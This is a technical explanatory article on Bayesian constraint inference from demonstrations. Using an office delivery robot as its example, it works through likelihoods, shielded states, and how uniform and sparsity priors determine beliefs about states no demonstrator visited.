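# How the prior over constraints determines beliefs about states no demonstrator visited

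## Constraints, demonstrations and priors

Constraint inference is the problem of working out, from recordings of an agent doing a task, which states or actions the agent was avoiding. It matters in robotics and machine learning because people often follow rules they would struggle to write down in full. A machine can try to recover those rules from recordings of people at work, but the recordings cover only part of the world in which the machine will later operate. Outside that part, its beliefs about what is forbidden depend heavily on its initial assumptions, known in Bayesian statistics as a prior.

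A delivery robot in an office building has spent a month recording staff as they carry parcels around the west half of the building. They cut through the copy room but walk around the atrium, although crossing it would save them time. None of the recorded trips goes into the east half. The robot then receives a parcel for a desk there, and the shortest route runs through a storeroom. The recordings give the robot good grounds for staying out of the atrium, but no evidence about the storeroom, because nobody entered it or made a detour to avoid it.

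### The task

A state describes the situation at one moment, here the robot's position in the building. An action is a choice open to the agent in that state, such as moving one metre north. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one trip. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the agent tries to maximise the total. For a courier, the reward might be minus the time spent walking. The states, the actions, the reward function and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice.

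A constraint is a rule that certain states, actions or features must be avoided, whatever reward they would bring. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a constraint set as the state-action pairs that break such a rule. In their example, a generic model of cars might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For a particular car on a particular road, a speed limit may rule out states above 100 km/h, and a weak engine may rule out actions that require accelerating faster than 4 m/s². A constraint on a feature rules out every state-action pair with some property, such as "on wet floor".

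A constraint behaves differently from a large penalty once the task changes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes two paths to a goal, a short one through a certain state that earns 10 and a longer one that earns 9. The demonstrator always takes the longer path. A learner could explain this by forbidding the state, or by charging a penalty of, say, 1.5 for entering it. If the longer path earns only 8 in a new environment, the short path still earns 8.5 after the penalty, so the learner with the penalty enters the state, while the learner with the constraint still avoids it.

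Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the usual name for constraint inference in machine learning, starts from a nominal reward and a set of demonstrations and looks for the constraints that best explain the behaviour. The nominal reward is the known task reward, before any constraint is added. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of an agent that pursues a task while respecting the constraints. Most methods treat the reward as known because many combinations of reward and constraints would produce the same trajectories, so the data can hardly separate the two if both are unknown.

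The nominal reward can come from data. Scobee and Sastry first recorded people crossing an empty floor and fitted a reward to those walks. They then put an obstacle on the floor, recorded 16 volunteers walking to the same goal, and looked for constraints that would explain the change. Their algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the room, but it also wrongly marked three free cells as constrained.

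### Why the data are one-sided

A demonstrator who respects the constraints never enters a forbidden state, so the learner sees examples only of allowed states, unlike in most classification problems, where it sees examples of both classes. It can only infer that a state is forbidden from routes that would have earned more reward but that the demonstrator did not take.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, built an algorithm on this inference. If the demonstrator is optimal, any trajectory that better meets the demonstrator's objective and obeys all the known rules must break an unknown one. In their smallest example, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid minimises the length of its path while staying out of a U-shaped region. Before any demonstration there are 2^25 possible forbidden regions, about 33.5 million. Four demonstrations, used only as proof that the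 visited cells are allowed, cut that number to 256, because eight cells remain unvisited and each could be allowed or forbidden. When the algorithm also used the shorter paths that the agent had not taken, three possibilities were left.

The demonstrations reduced the number of cells in doubt from three to two, but could not reduce it to one, because no available task had a shorter route that passed through only one of the remaining two. At least one of these cells had to be forbidden, but the demonstrations could not show which. In general, a declined route shows that something along it is forbidden but not where, and the longer the route, the less it reveals about any single state on it.

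The inference also depends on the demonstrator being good at the task. People dawdle and take odd turns, so a lower-cost route they didn't take isn't necessarily forbidden. Chou and colleagues, working with recordings from a driving simulator, treated a route as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the cost of the human's route. Between 90% and 100%, they reduced the probability that the route was unsafe linearly from one to zero.

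Even a perfect driver's demonstrations are ambiguous, because the driver avoids both hitting trees and being two metres from a tree at full speed, when no steering will help. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that safe demonstrations cannot separate states where failure has happened from states where it has become inevitable. At best, a learner recovers the set containing both kinds of state. That set depends on the vehicle, since a car with better brakes could safely enter some of the states in it.

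### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inference makes this reasoning quantitative. The prior is the probability of each possible constraint before any demonstrations. The likelihood is the probability of the observed demonstrations if a given constraint held. It comes from a model of the demonstrator, typically one in which trajectories with higher reward are more probable. The posterior is the probability of each possible constraint given the demonstrations, and Bayes' rule makes it proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

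Suppose the robot starts with a 20% probability that the atrium is forbidden and an 80% probability that it is allowed. If the atrium were allowed, 70% of couriers would cut across it and 30% would go round anyway. If it were forbidden, all of them would go round. The robot then sees three couriers go round.

Under "forbidden" the probability of that observation is 1. Under "allowed" it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for "forbidden" and 0.8 × 0.027 = 0.0216 for "allowed". Rescaled to add up to one, these become 90% and 10%. A robot with a prior of 1% for "forbidden" would have reached only 27% on the same evidence.

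| Couriers who went round | Belief that the atrium is forbidden, prior 20% | Same belief, prior 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 45% | 3% |
| 2 | 74% | 10% |
| 3 | 90% | 27% |

The two columns would converge as more couriers went round, and after ten both robots would be almost certain, so the prior matters less and less for the atrium. The calculation assumes that the couriers choose independently, though, and three colleagues walking together are closer to one observation than to three.

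### Visited, avoided and irrelevant states

The demonstrations leave the building divided into states of three kinds, and the prior has a different amount of work to do in each.

The couriers visited the copy room, so if they respect every constraint, the copy room is allowed. Only a prior that was certain the room is forbidden could overrule this. But the couriers may not respect every constraint. Scobee and Sastry's method needs every demonstration to be free of violations, and a single trespass by one courier is enough to remove a real constraint from consideration.

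The atrium was conspicuously avoided, meaning that the demonstrators never entered it despite its high visit probability. A state's visit probability is the chance that one trajectory of the modelled demonstrator would pass through it if it were allowed. For the atrium this was 70%, so three detours around it were strong evidence that it was forbidden.

No courier on a trip within the west half would have gone to the storeroom in the east wing, whether it was locked or unlocked. The recorded trips are therefore equally probable under both hypotheses, and the robot's belief about the storeroom stays at its prior. The atrium and the storeroom are both undemonstrated states, meaning that they appear in no demonstration, but only the storeroom is also a state without evidence. A state without evidence is an undemonstrated state whose avoidance is equally probable whether it is forbidden or allowed.

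In Scobee and Sastry's simulations, agents travelled from the bottom-left corner of a grid to the bottom-right, and one of the true constraints forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. That move leads away from the goal, so almost no agent would have chosen it even if it were allowed. After 100 demonstrations, the algorithm had still not listed it as a constraint, which was reasonable because the demonstrations gave almost no evidence that it was forbidden.

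Even when every demonstrator avoids a region, the demonstrations may give no direct evidence about the states in its middle. A courier who stays off the edge of an atrium, for example, never has to decide whether to enter its centre. Chou and colleagues prove a version of this for agents that move at most a fixed distance per step. From safe demonstrations alone, a learner can be certain that a state is forbidden only if the state lies within one step of the forbidden region's boundary. Most people would sensibly assume that the inside of an obstacle is solid too, but that assumption has to come from the prior.

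### A single estimate or a full posterior

A learner can report the whole posterior or a single estimate. The most common single estimate is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the constraint hypothesis with the highest posterior probability.

Suppose a learner assigns probabilities to three hypotheses about the two doubtful cells in Chou and colleagues' grid, A and B: 40% to "only A is forbidden", 35% to "only B" and 25% to "both". The MAP estimate is "only A", which classifies B as allowed, even though the probability that B is forbidden is 60%. A planner that received only the MAP estimate would route through B as if it were certainly allowed.

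Averaging over the hypotheses partly fixes this. It gives a 65% chance that A is forbidden and a 60% chance that B is, so both cells look risky. But the two averages don't show that at least one of the cells must be forbidden. Someone who had only these averages and treated them as independent probabilities would calculate a 14% chance (0.35 × 0.40) that both cells are allowed, when the posterior probability is zero.

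A cautious alternative needs no probabilities over the surviving hypotheses. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) counts a state as guaranteed safe only if it is safe under every hypothesis consistent with the demonstrations, and as guaranteed unsafe only if it is unsafe under all of them. Cells A and B would get neither label, and a planner would still have to decide what to do about them.

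Early methods returned a single estimate of the constraints. Scobee and Sastry assumed that all constraints were equally probable beforehand and searched for the one set that made the demonstrations most likely, and by 2021 other groups had extended the approach to neural networks. A 2019 Bayesian method, described in a survey by Liu and colleagues, put a prior on constraints but kept only the MAP estimate. *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 workshop paper by Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar, and its journal version, *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022), introduced inference of the full posterior. Their algorithm samples whole constraint sets, so in practice it is limited to small, discrete environments. A 2023 method replaced the sampling with a neural network that outputs an approximate posterior,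 but according to *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it then returns the mean constraint as a point estimate.

Of the 18 methods that Liu and colleagues tabulate, six address demonstrations that cover only part of the environment, all dating from 2022 or later. The survey still lists identifying the true constraint among the field's difficulties, and notes that most tests are done in simulation. Newer work addresses the shortage of evidence in several ways. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses the learner's uncertainty to choose which demonstrations to request next, and *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) takes part of its prior from a language model. Some newer work still produces a single estimate. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*,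 Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) train one neural network on safe demonstrations and simulated higher-reward detours near them, which substitute for unrecorded forbidden behaviour.

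## Why undemonstrated states keep their prior probability

In the atrium example, the robot already knew that 70% of couriers would cross the atrium if allowed. A learner usually has to work out that number from a model of the demonstrator, and many methods use the model that Scobee and Sastry adapted from earlier work on learning rewards. Under this model, a short calculation shows how much N demonstrations change the belief about a state that none of them visited, and for some states the change is zero.

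### The maximum-entropy likelihood

The model treats the demonstrator as someone who picks whole trajectories at random but prefers those with a higher reward. If a trajectory ξ earns a total reward R(ξ) and respects the constraint set C, its probability is

P(ξ | C) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C)

A trajectory that breaks any constraint in C has probability zero. Any other trajectory has probability e^R / Z(C), where R is its reward and Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all the trajectories that C allows, up to some maximum length. Dividing by Z(C) makes the probabilities add up to one. The model is called "maximum entropy" because it is the most random distribution that matches the demonstrator's average behaviour on a chosen set of features.

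Suppose a courier has three routes across the west half of the building. Crossing the atrium takes 2 minutes, the corridor around it takes 2.85, and the route past the loading bay takes 8. If the reward is minus the number of minutes, the three routes have weights of 0.1353, 0.0578 and 0.0003. These add up to a Z of about 0.1935, so the courier takes the atrium 70% of the time, the corridor 30% and the loading bay route 0.2%.

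Forbidding the atrium removes the largest weight from the sum, so Z drops to 0.0582 and the probability of the corridor rises from 30% to 99%. Forbidding the loading bay instead leaves Z at 0.1932, and the corridor stays at 30%. A recorded trip along the corridor is therefore more than three times as probable if the atrium is forbidden, while forbidding the loading bay barely changes its probability.

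The probabilities of N independent demonstrations multiply, so if all of them respect C, their joint probability is e raised to their total reward, divided by Z(C)^N. Because the total reward doesn't depend on the constraints, the likelihoods of the surviving hypotheses differ only through Z(C).

### From the likelihood to the odds

Take a state s that no demonstration visited, and compare two hypotheses that agree about every other state. Under C, s is allowed. Under the other, written C + s, it is forbidden. Moving from the first to the second removes every trajectory that passes through s from the sum. Those trajectories had a combined probability of p, the visit probability of s, so they made up a fraction p of Z(C). What remains is

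Z(C + s) = (1 − p) × Z(C)

The demonstrations are therefore (1 − p)^(−N) times as probable if s is forbidden, and Bayes' rule gives

posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − p)^(−N)

For the atrium, with p = 0.7 and three couriers, the factor is 1/0.027, or 37, which raised the robot's belief from 20% to 90%. The table below applies the formula to 20 demonstrations.

| Visit probability p | Factor on the odds | Belief that s is forbidden, prior 0.05 | Same belief, prior 0.5 |
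|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 1.02 | 0.051 | 0.505 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 1,253 | 0.985 | 0.999 |

No demonstrator visited any of the four states, but the demonstrations still nearly settle whether the state in the bottom row is constrained, under either prior. They provide no evidence about the state in the first row and almost none about the state in the second, so the learner's beliefs about those two states barely change.

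When p is small, the factor is close to e^(Np), where Np is the expected number of demonstrations that pass through s if it is allowed. With p = 0.001 and 20 demonstrations, that number is 0.02, so the demonstrations would probably miss s even if it were allowed. To raise a prior of 0.05 to even odds, the learner needs 9 demonstrations if p is 0.3, 28 if p is 0.1, and nearly 3,000 if p is 0.001.

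If the demonstrations are of different tasks, p differs from trip to trip, and each trip contributes its own factor of 1/(1 − p). One trip with a visit probability of 0.3 provides as much evidence as about 356 trips with a visit probability of 0.001. A large data set can therefore contain very little evidence about a particular room. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* points out that people normally record demonstrations without the learner's uncertainty in mind.

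In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) extend the same likelihood to groups of demonstrators with different preferences and describe the same pattern. Forbidding an unvisited state on an optimal path changes the likelihood greatly, while forbidding one on the periphery hardly changes it. They add that the effect depends on the layout. Forbidding one state removes a large share of Z when there are few ways through, but little when there are many interchangeable routes, unless the state is a bottleneck.

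The factor (1 − p)^(−N) is never less than one, so if no demonstrator visits a state, the demonstrations can raise the probability that it is constrained or leave it unchanged, but they can't lower it. Scobee and Sastry note that a learner that maximised the likelihood over all possible constraint sets would therefore forbid everything the demonstrators had not visited. Their greedy algorithm avoids this only by stopping early. In a Bayesian treatment, the prior counteracts the tendency to forbid unvisited states.

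A similar result holds when actions have uncertain outcomes. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, replace (1 − p) with a ratio of two normalising constants, one computed with the extra constraint and one without. If outcomes are certain, this ratio is the probability that a trajectory avoids s. They tested the method on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid where each move had a 10% chance of slipping in a random direction. The sixth constraint their algorithm chose was false and lay on the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, while the algorithm missed true constraints outside that area. The formula predicts roughly this result, since a state on the edge still has some probability of being visited and a state well outside has almost none.

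### Shielded states

How likely a demonstrator is to visit a state depends on which other states are forbidden. Suppose the only shortcut between two offices runs through room A and then room B, and 30% of couriers would take it if both rooms were open. Each room independently has a 0.05 prior probability of being forbidden, and 20 couriers go the long way round.

Forbidding either room closes the shortcut, so "only A", "only B" and "both" explain the data equally well. The posterior probability that at least one room is forbidden is 99%, but for each room separately it is only 51%. The 0.985 in the table applies to a state whose being forbidden is the only possible explanation for the missing visits.

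If the robot then finds a "no entry" sign on room A, its probability that room B is closed falls from 51% back to the prior of 5%. With A closed, no courier could have used the shortcut anyway, so the fact that nobody walked through B is no longer evidence that B is closed.

A cell enclosed by a ring of forbidden cells also keeps its prior probability of being forbidden. Every trajectory to that cell must cross the ring and therefore already has probability zero, so forbidding the cell as well removes nothing from Z. Its visit probability is 0, and the factor on its odds is 1^N = 1 for any number of demonstrations N.

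In practice the learner is never quite certain that the ring is closed, so the demonstrations can still slightly change its belief about the middle cell. If it is 99% sure that the ring is closed, and its prior gives each cell an independent 0.05 probability of being constrained, then its probability for the middle cell must lie between 0.0495 and 0.0595, whatever it believes in the remaining 1% of cases. More demonstrations make the learner surer that the ring is closed, which brings its belief about the middle cell closer to the prior.

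Forbidden states can shield others from visits without completely surrounding them. In Scobee and Sastry's experiment with people walking around an obstacle, the algorithm did not mark every cell of the obstacle as forbidden. The cells it had already marked made visits to the rest unlikely, so marking those too would have explained little more of the people's behaviour. For a perfect optimiser, the counterpart is the one-step layer of Chou and colleagues, who prove that it shrinks to the boundary itself when trajectories are continuous.

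### When the visit probability is wrong

To use the odds formula, the learner has to calculate the visit probability p. This requires a known nominal reward and correct models of how actions change the state and how carefully the demonstrator pursues the reward. An error in any of these changes p, and the formula then counts the error as evidence N times.

Scobee and Sastry's full likelihood multiplies the reward by a parameter β, which describes how closely the demonstrator sticks to the task. At β = 0 the demonstrator moves at random. As β grows, the demonstrator gets closer to optimising perfectly, and the likelihood approaches the yes-or-no rule that any better route must break a constraint. The courier example used β = 1.

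Suppose the atrium is known to be forbidden, so the couriers choose between the corridor and the loading bay, which is in fact open. Twenty of them take the corridor. With the correct β, an open loading bay has a visit probability of 0.6% per trip, so the probability that it is forbidden rises only from a prior of 5% to 5.6%. A learner that uses β = 0.2 instead assumes the couriers mind a long walk much less, and calculates a visit probability of 26%. After 20 trips without a visit, it assigns a 96% probability to the loading bay being forbidden. Another 20 such trips would raise that above 99.9%.

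The opposite error, underestimating the visit probability, makes the learner miss real constraints. If a demonstration would visit an unconstrained state with probability 0.3 but the learner calculates 0.01, then 20 demonstrations without a visit raise its belief that the state is constrained from 5% to only 6%, when they should raise it to 98.5%. The learner treats strong evidence as if it were almost no evidence, so its belief again comes almost entirely from the prior.

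Habit can also make the exponent N too large. If the 20 trips came from 5 decisions, each repeated on four trips, the belief in the bottom row of the table would be 24% instead of 98.5%.

Mistakes about the reward are probably the hardest to notice. Couriers who stay out of a courtyard because it is cold look exactly like couriers who are not allowed in, unless the reward includes a penalty for being cold. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) similarly predicts that if demonstrators are bad at the task, its method would find some other set of constraints under which their poor choices look optimal.

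Shah and colleagues object to the assumption that all demonstrators share one known reward, and their method infers the rewards from the data. In their main example, ten trajectories come from a walker who likes grass and ten from one who likes rocks, and neither may enter the water. The algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also wrongly marked several cells that neither walker had visited. Shah and colleagues attribute these errors to the limited coverage of the demonstrations.

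Coverage can't be the whole explanation, though. If the walkers had no reason to visit those cells, p would be close to zero and the likelihood would give no grounds for forbidding them. The rule for accepting a constraint may be part of the problem, because it uses the average gain in log-likelihood per trajectory. One experiment sets the threshold at 0.05, which accepts a state as a constraint once its visit probability is above about 5%, whether there are two demonstrations or two thousand. With two, the odds that a state at this threshold is forbidden have grown by only about 10%.

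Fitting two types of walker instead of one barely reduced these false constraints. Over 50 runs, the method wrongly marked 2.1% of the allowed states as constrained when it fitted two types and 2.2% when it fitted one.

If a learner also has to estimate how actions change the state, its estimates are least reliable away from the recorded trips. Zhang and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method. Their simulated detours also stay too close to the recorded trips to provide evidence about distant states.

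### What the prior supplies

Even with a perfect model of the demonstrator, some states have a visit probability of zero. To see where the belief about such a state comes from, call it u, and let v stand for the status of all the states on which the demonstrations do bear. The robot's recordings bear on the west half of the building, for example, and u might be the storeroom in the east. Then

P(u | data) = the sum over all v of P(u | v) × P(v | data)

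The demonstrations appear only in the second term, the posterior for v. The first term, P(u | v), is the prior probability that u is forbidden given the status of the other states. The learner's belief about u is the average of these conditional probabilities, weighted by the posterior for v.

Statisticians know this result from other problems in which the data can't determine everything of interest. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, splits the unknowns into a part that affects the distribution of the data and a part that does not. He notes that no data set changes the distribution of the second part given the first.

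In one HIV survey of 787 people, 699 tested negative, 52 tested positive and 36 results were missing. Under a neutral prior, every share of positives among the missing results, from 0 to 1, is equally likely, and testing more people doesn't change this. The share of positives in the whole sample could therefore be anywhere from 6.6% to 11.2%. The assumption that missing results are like observed ones narrows this range to an estimate of about 6.9%.

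Constraint priors can also provide such links. Suppose there is also a storeroom in the west half that each courier would visit with probability 0.3 if it were allowed, and 20 couriers avoided it. Starting from a prior of 5%, the robot becomes 98.5% sure that the west storeroom is forbidden. The east storeroom also has a prior of 5%, but the recorded trips provide no direct evidence about it. The three priors in the table all give each storeroom a 5% chance of being forbidden and differ only in how they link the two rooms.

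| Assumed link between the storerooms | P(east forbidden), if west is forbidden | P(east forbidden), if west is allowed | Belief about the east storeroom after the 20 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| They usually follow the same rule | 60% | 2.1% | 59% |
| At most one of them is forbidden | 0% | 5.3% | 0.1% |

The first row is an independent prior, under which learning that one state is forbidden leaves the belief about every other state unchanged. P(u | v) therefore equals P(u), and so does the weighted average, whatever the demonstrations were. A state without evidence is sure to keep its original probability only under a prior of this kind. In the other two rows the belief changes, but the demonstrations determine only how sure the robot is about the west storeroom. The assumed link determines the direction and size of the change in the east.

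Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, treat this as a route by which data can be informative about quantities that they do not determine. If a prior allows only a single rectangular obstacle, for example, evidence about its edges also settles the interior, because P(u | v) is 1 for every cell between them. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) uses an assumed shape in this way to extend Chou and colleagues' result from the outer layer of a forbidden region to all the states that layer implies. The shielded cell in the middle of the ring is then forbidden with certainty, although the demonstrations still provide no direct evidence about it.

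The data can favour one prior over another without showing which link is correct. For the HIV survey, Gustafson gave equal prior weight to two models, one that leaves the missing results unrestricted and one in which they resemble the observed ones. The data raised the second model's weight to 79%, although they contain nothing about what the missing results were. The weight shifted because the unrestricted model's prior had given a lower probability to a share of missing results as small as 36 in 787. The same can happen with constraints. Demonstrations favour the prior that better predicted the states they give evidence about, but that prior can still be wrong about the link to the east storeroom.

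## Priors that treat each state separately: uniform and sparse

The simplest priors treat states as independent and usually give each one the same probability of being forbidden. A state without evidence keeps that probability, so the chosen value determines what the robot believes about every room the couriers had no reason to enter. The probability is 0.5 under a uniform prior over sets of states and much lower under a sparsity prior.

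### A coin toss for every room

With n states there are 2^n possible sets of forbidden states. A modeller with no idea which set is right might give each the same probability, 1/2^n. Any one state belongs to exactly half of the sets, so its probability of being forbidden is 0.5, whether or not the others are forbidden. Tossing a fair coin for each state to decide whether it is forbidden would produce the same prior.

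Suppose the robot has no evidence about 100 rooms in the east wing. The number of forbidden rooms then follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so the robot is more than 99.9% sure that between 30 and 70 are forbidden. Although the prior expresses ignorance about each room, it makes the robot confident about the total, and no number of trips in the west half will change this forecast.

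This forecast makes it hard to plan a route. A corridor through ten such states is open with probability 0.5^10, or about 1 in 1,000, and in a large area the other routes are probably blocked too. According to percolation theory, which studies paths through random grids, a robot that moves in four directions almost certainly has no open path across a large square grid if each cell is open with probability below about 0.593. A robot with a uniform prior would therefore consider a large unrecorded area impassable before seeing any of it.

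The first algorithm to infer a full posterior over constraints, Papadimitriou and colleagues' Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (BICRL), seems to have started from a uniform prior. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, BICRL represents a constraint set as a list of zeros and ones, one for each state, and begins with an "uninformative" prior, which for yes-or-no labels ordinarily means a uniform one. The posterior mean for a state without evidence would then stay at 0.5. The MAP estimate would give that state an arbitrary label, because two sets that differ only in that state are equally probable.

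BICRL also has a hierarchical version, which infers constraints in separate parts of the domain and then combines them. An independent prior suits this division because no state's prior depends on whether other states are forbidden. The likelihood can still connect the parts, because forbidden rooms in one can shield rooms in another.

Under a uniform prior, the answer can also depend heavily on how the learner summarises the posterior. Suppose each of the 100 rooms lies on its own route, each courier would visit any given room with probability 0.001 if it were allowed, and 20 couriers visited none of them. This is so little evidence that the mean number of forbidden rooms rises only from 50 under the prior to 50.5 under the posterior. The MAP estimate, however, is that all 100 are forbidden. It equals the maximum-likelihood estimate because a uniform prior doesn't penalise extra forbidden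 rooms, and forbidding another unvisited room always raises the likelihood slightly.

Scobee and Sastry assumed a uniform prior, so they had to keep their algorithm from forbidding everything it had not observed. The set of all 100 rooms is the most probable single set, but its posterior probability is only about 2 in 10^30. Nearly all the probability belongs to sets of around 50 rooms, which are individually slightly less probable but far more numerous.

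### Uniform over what?

A prior is uniform only over a particular list of alternatives, and different lists lead to different beliefs about the same room. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2022) extended Scobee and Sastry's method to systems with continuous motion. It tested the method on a simulated pendulum, with the possible angles and speeds divided into a 10 × 10 grid. It also assumed a uniform prior, but over 100 constraints that each forbid a single cell, so each cell started with a 1% chance of being forbidden instead of 50%.

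A third prior makes every number of forbidden rooms from 0 to 100 equally probable, and then makes all sets of a given size equally probable. The table compares the three priors for the 100 rooms.

| Uniform over | Chance that a given room is forbidden | Forbidden rooms expected | Chance for a room after learning that 20 others are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sets of rooms | 50% | 50 ± 5 | 50% |
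| Single rooms, exactly one forbidden | 1% | 1 | 1.25% |
| The number of forbidden rooms | 50% | 50 ± 29 | 4.5% |

A modeller could defend any of these as the prior that assumes nothing. Only the prior over all sets treats the rooms as independent. Under the prior over numbers, 20 allowed rooms are evidence that forbidden rooms are rare.

The single-cell prior also links the cells, because evidence that one cell is forbidden is evidence that the others are not. Suppose 20 demonstrations avoid a cell with a visit probability of 0.3, and the other 99 cells have a visit probability of zero. The first cell's probability of being forbidden rises from 1% to 93%, and each other cell's falls from 1% to 0.07%. This is reasonable if exactly one cell is forbidden, as in each pendulum test, where Stocking and colleagues found that the forbidden cell ranked among the most probable after only a few demonstrations.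 If two cells were forbidden, however, strong evidence for one would make the learner assign a very low probability to the other.

Their method also shows how little the demonstrations contribute to the ranking of unvisited cells. Before the learner sees any demonstrations, the method simulates 10,000 trajectories of an unconstrained demonstrator and ranks the cells by how many trajectories enter them. The demonstrations then only remove the cells they pass through, and the order of the remaining cells stays the same.

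The same difficulty arises when a system learns rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study the most popular prior for that problem, which draws the reward of every action in every state uniformly from −1 to 1. They argue that under a neutral prior, an optimal demonstrator would be equally likely to follow any policy, meaning any rule that picks an action in each state. They prove that the uniform prior does not meet this condition in some environments, because one policy is optimal for a larger share of the possible rewards than another. The result also holds for two common models of imperfect demonstrators.

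For example, a courier can leave by the west door, which leads to one desk, or by the east door, which leads to two. Each desk has a reward drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, and nothing else affects the choice. The better of the two eastern desks has a higher reward than the western desk with probability 2/3, so under this prior the courier goes east with that probability. There are four policies, since each also specifies which eastern desk the courier would choose. The two that send the courier west have a probability of 1/6 each, and the two that send the courier east have 1/3 each.

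Their theorems concern rewards, not priors over forbidden states, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose one route to a desk passes through one unrecorded room, a longer route passes through two other unrecorded rooms, and a courier takes the shortest open route. If every set of forbidden rooms is equally likely, the courier takes the short route with probability 50% and the long one with probability 12.5%, and can't reach the desk at all with probability 37.5%. This prior is therefore far from uniform over what the courier will do.

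Lazzati and Metelli remove the bias by drawing rewards from a different set. They bound both the total future reward an optimal agent can expect from each state and how much worse each action is than the best one. All deterministic policies are then equally probable for an optimal demonstrator, and a similar result holds for imperfect demonstrators. But they note that this equality may fail in a different environment, so a prior that is neutral about the west half of the building might not be neutral about the east half.

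Even the corrected prior leads to definite assumptions about unvisited states. The method averages the rewards that are consistent with the demonstrations and plans with the average. For an optimal demonstrator, an action in a visited state gets a reward of 1 if the demonstrator took it and 0 otherwise, while every action in an unvisited state gets one divided by the number of actions, or 0.2 if there are five. For the two models of imperfect demonstrators, the algorithms give every action in an unvisited state the lowest reward they use. A planner would therefore treat the same unvisited state as average if the demonstrator is modeled as optimal, and as the worst if the demonstrator is modeled as imperfect.

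### The sparsity prior

In most buildings, fewer than half the rooms are forbidden, and a sparsity prior reflects this. In its simplest form, each state is independently forbidden with a small probability ρ. This is a Bernoulli prior, and the uniform prior over sets is the special case ρ = 0.5. With ρ = 0.05, the robot expects 5 ± 2.2 of the 100 eastern rooms to be forbidden, and a corridor through ten of them is open with probability 60%.

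Let |C| be the number of forbidden states in a set C, out of n states in total. The prior probability of the set is

P(C) = ρ^|C| × (1 − ρ)^(n − |C|)

Forbidding one more state replaces a factor of 1 − ρ with ρ. In logarithms, this subtracts log((1 − ρ)/ρ) from the set's score. The penalty is log 19, or about 2.94, for ρ = 0.05 and 4.60 for ρ = 0.01. At ρ = 0.5 the penalty is zero, which is why the MAP estimate under a uniform prior forbids so much.

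By the odds formula, N demonstrations that avoid a state with visit probability p raise the log-likelihood by −N log(1 − p) if the state is forbidden. The MAP estimate marks the state as forbidden only if this gain exceeds the penalty, which means that

p > 1 − (ρ/(1 − ρ))^(1/N)

For ρ = 0.05 and N = 20, the MAP estimate classifies the state as forbidden only if its visit probability p exceeds about 0.137. The threshold is 0.445 with 5 demonstrations and 0.029 with 100. A state without evidence has p = 0, so the MAP estimate classifies it as allowed for any ρ below 0.5 and any number of demonstrations.

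The cut-off is where the posterior probability of being forbidden crosses one half, and the MAP estimate doesn't show how close a state is to it. With ρ = 0.05 and 20 demonstrations, a state with a visit probability of 0.13 has a 46% posterior probability of being forbidden, while the storeroom has 5%. The MAP estimate classifies both as allowed.

In the earlier example of a shortcut through rooms A and B, forbidding both rooms explains the couriers' detours no better than forbidding one, and it adds another 2.94 to the penalty. The MAP estimate therefore forbids one of the rooms, picked arbitrarily, and allows the other, even though each has a 51% posterior probability of being forbidden. When forbidding one state is enough to explain why nobody visited several, a sparse estimate tends to forbid that one and allow the rest.

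ρ can vary between states. A modeller who knows that some of the eastern rooms are laboratories could set ρ to 0.4 for those rooms and 0.01 for the offices. With 20 demonstrations, the MAP estimate would then forbid an unvisited laboratory if its visit probability were above 0.02, and an unvisited office if its visit probability were above 0.205. For a room with ρ above 0.5, the penalty is negative, so the estimate forbids the room unless a demonstrator visits it. The modeller has to supply all of this information, because an independent prior gives the robot no way to infer which rooms resemble laboratories.

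### Sparse costs

Some methods learn a cost for entering each state instead of a yes-or-no label. Sparsity then means most costs are at or near zero. Two priors with this property behave quite differently.

The Laplace prior falls off exponentially on either side of zero. If costs can't be negative, only the positive half matters, and the density of a cost c is proportional to e^(−c/b), where b is the average cost. In the MAP estimate, this becomes an L1 penalty of c/b for each state, which sets many costs to exactly zero. Some neural-network methods add a similar term to their training loss.

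Under a spike-and-slab prior, each state's cost is exactly zero with probability 1 − ρ (the spike) and is drawn from a wide distribution with probability ρ (the slab). If every cost in the slab is infinite, this is the Bernoulli prior. BICRL uses a similar prior, giving each state a zero or a one and inferring a single penalty that applies to all the forbidden states.

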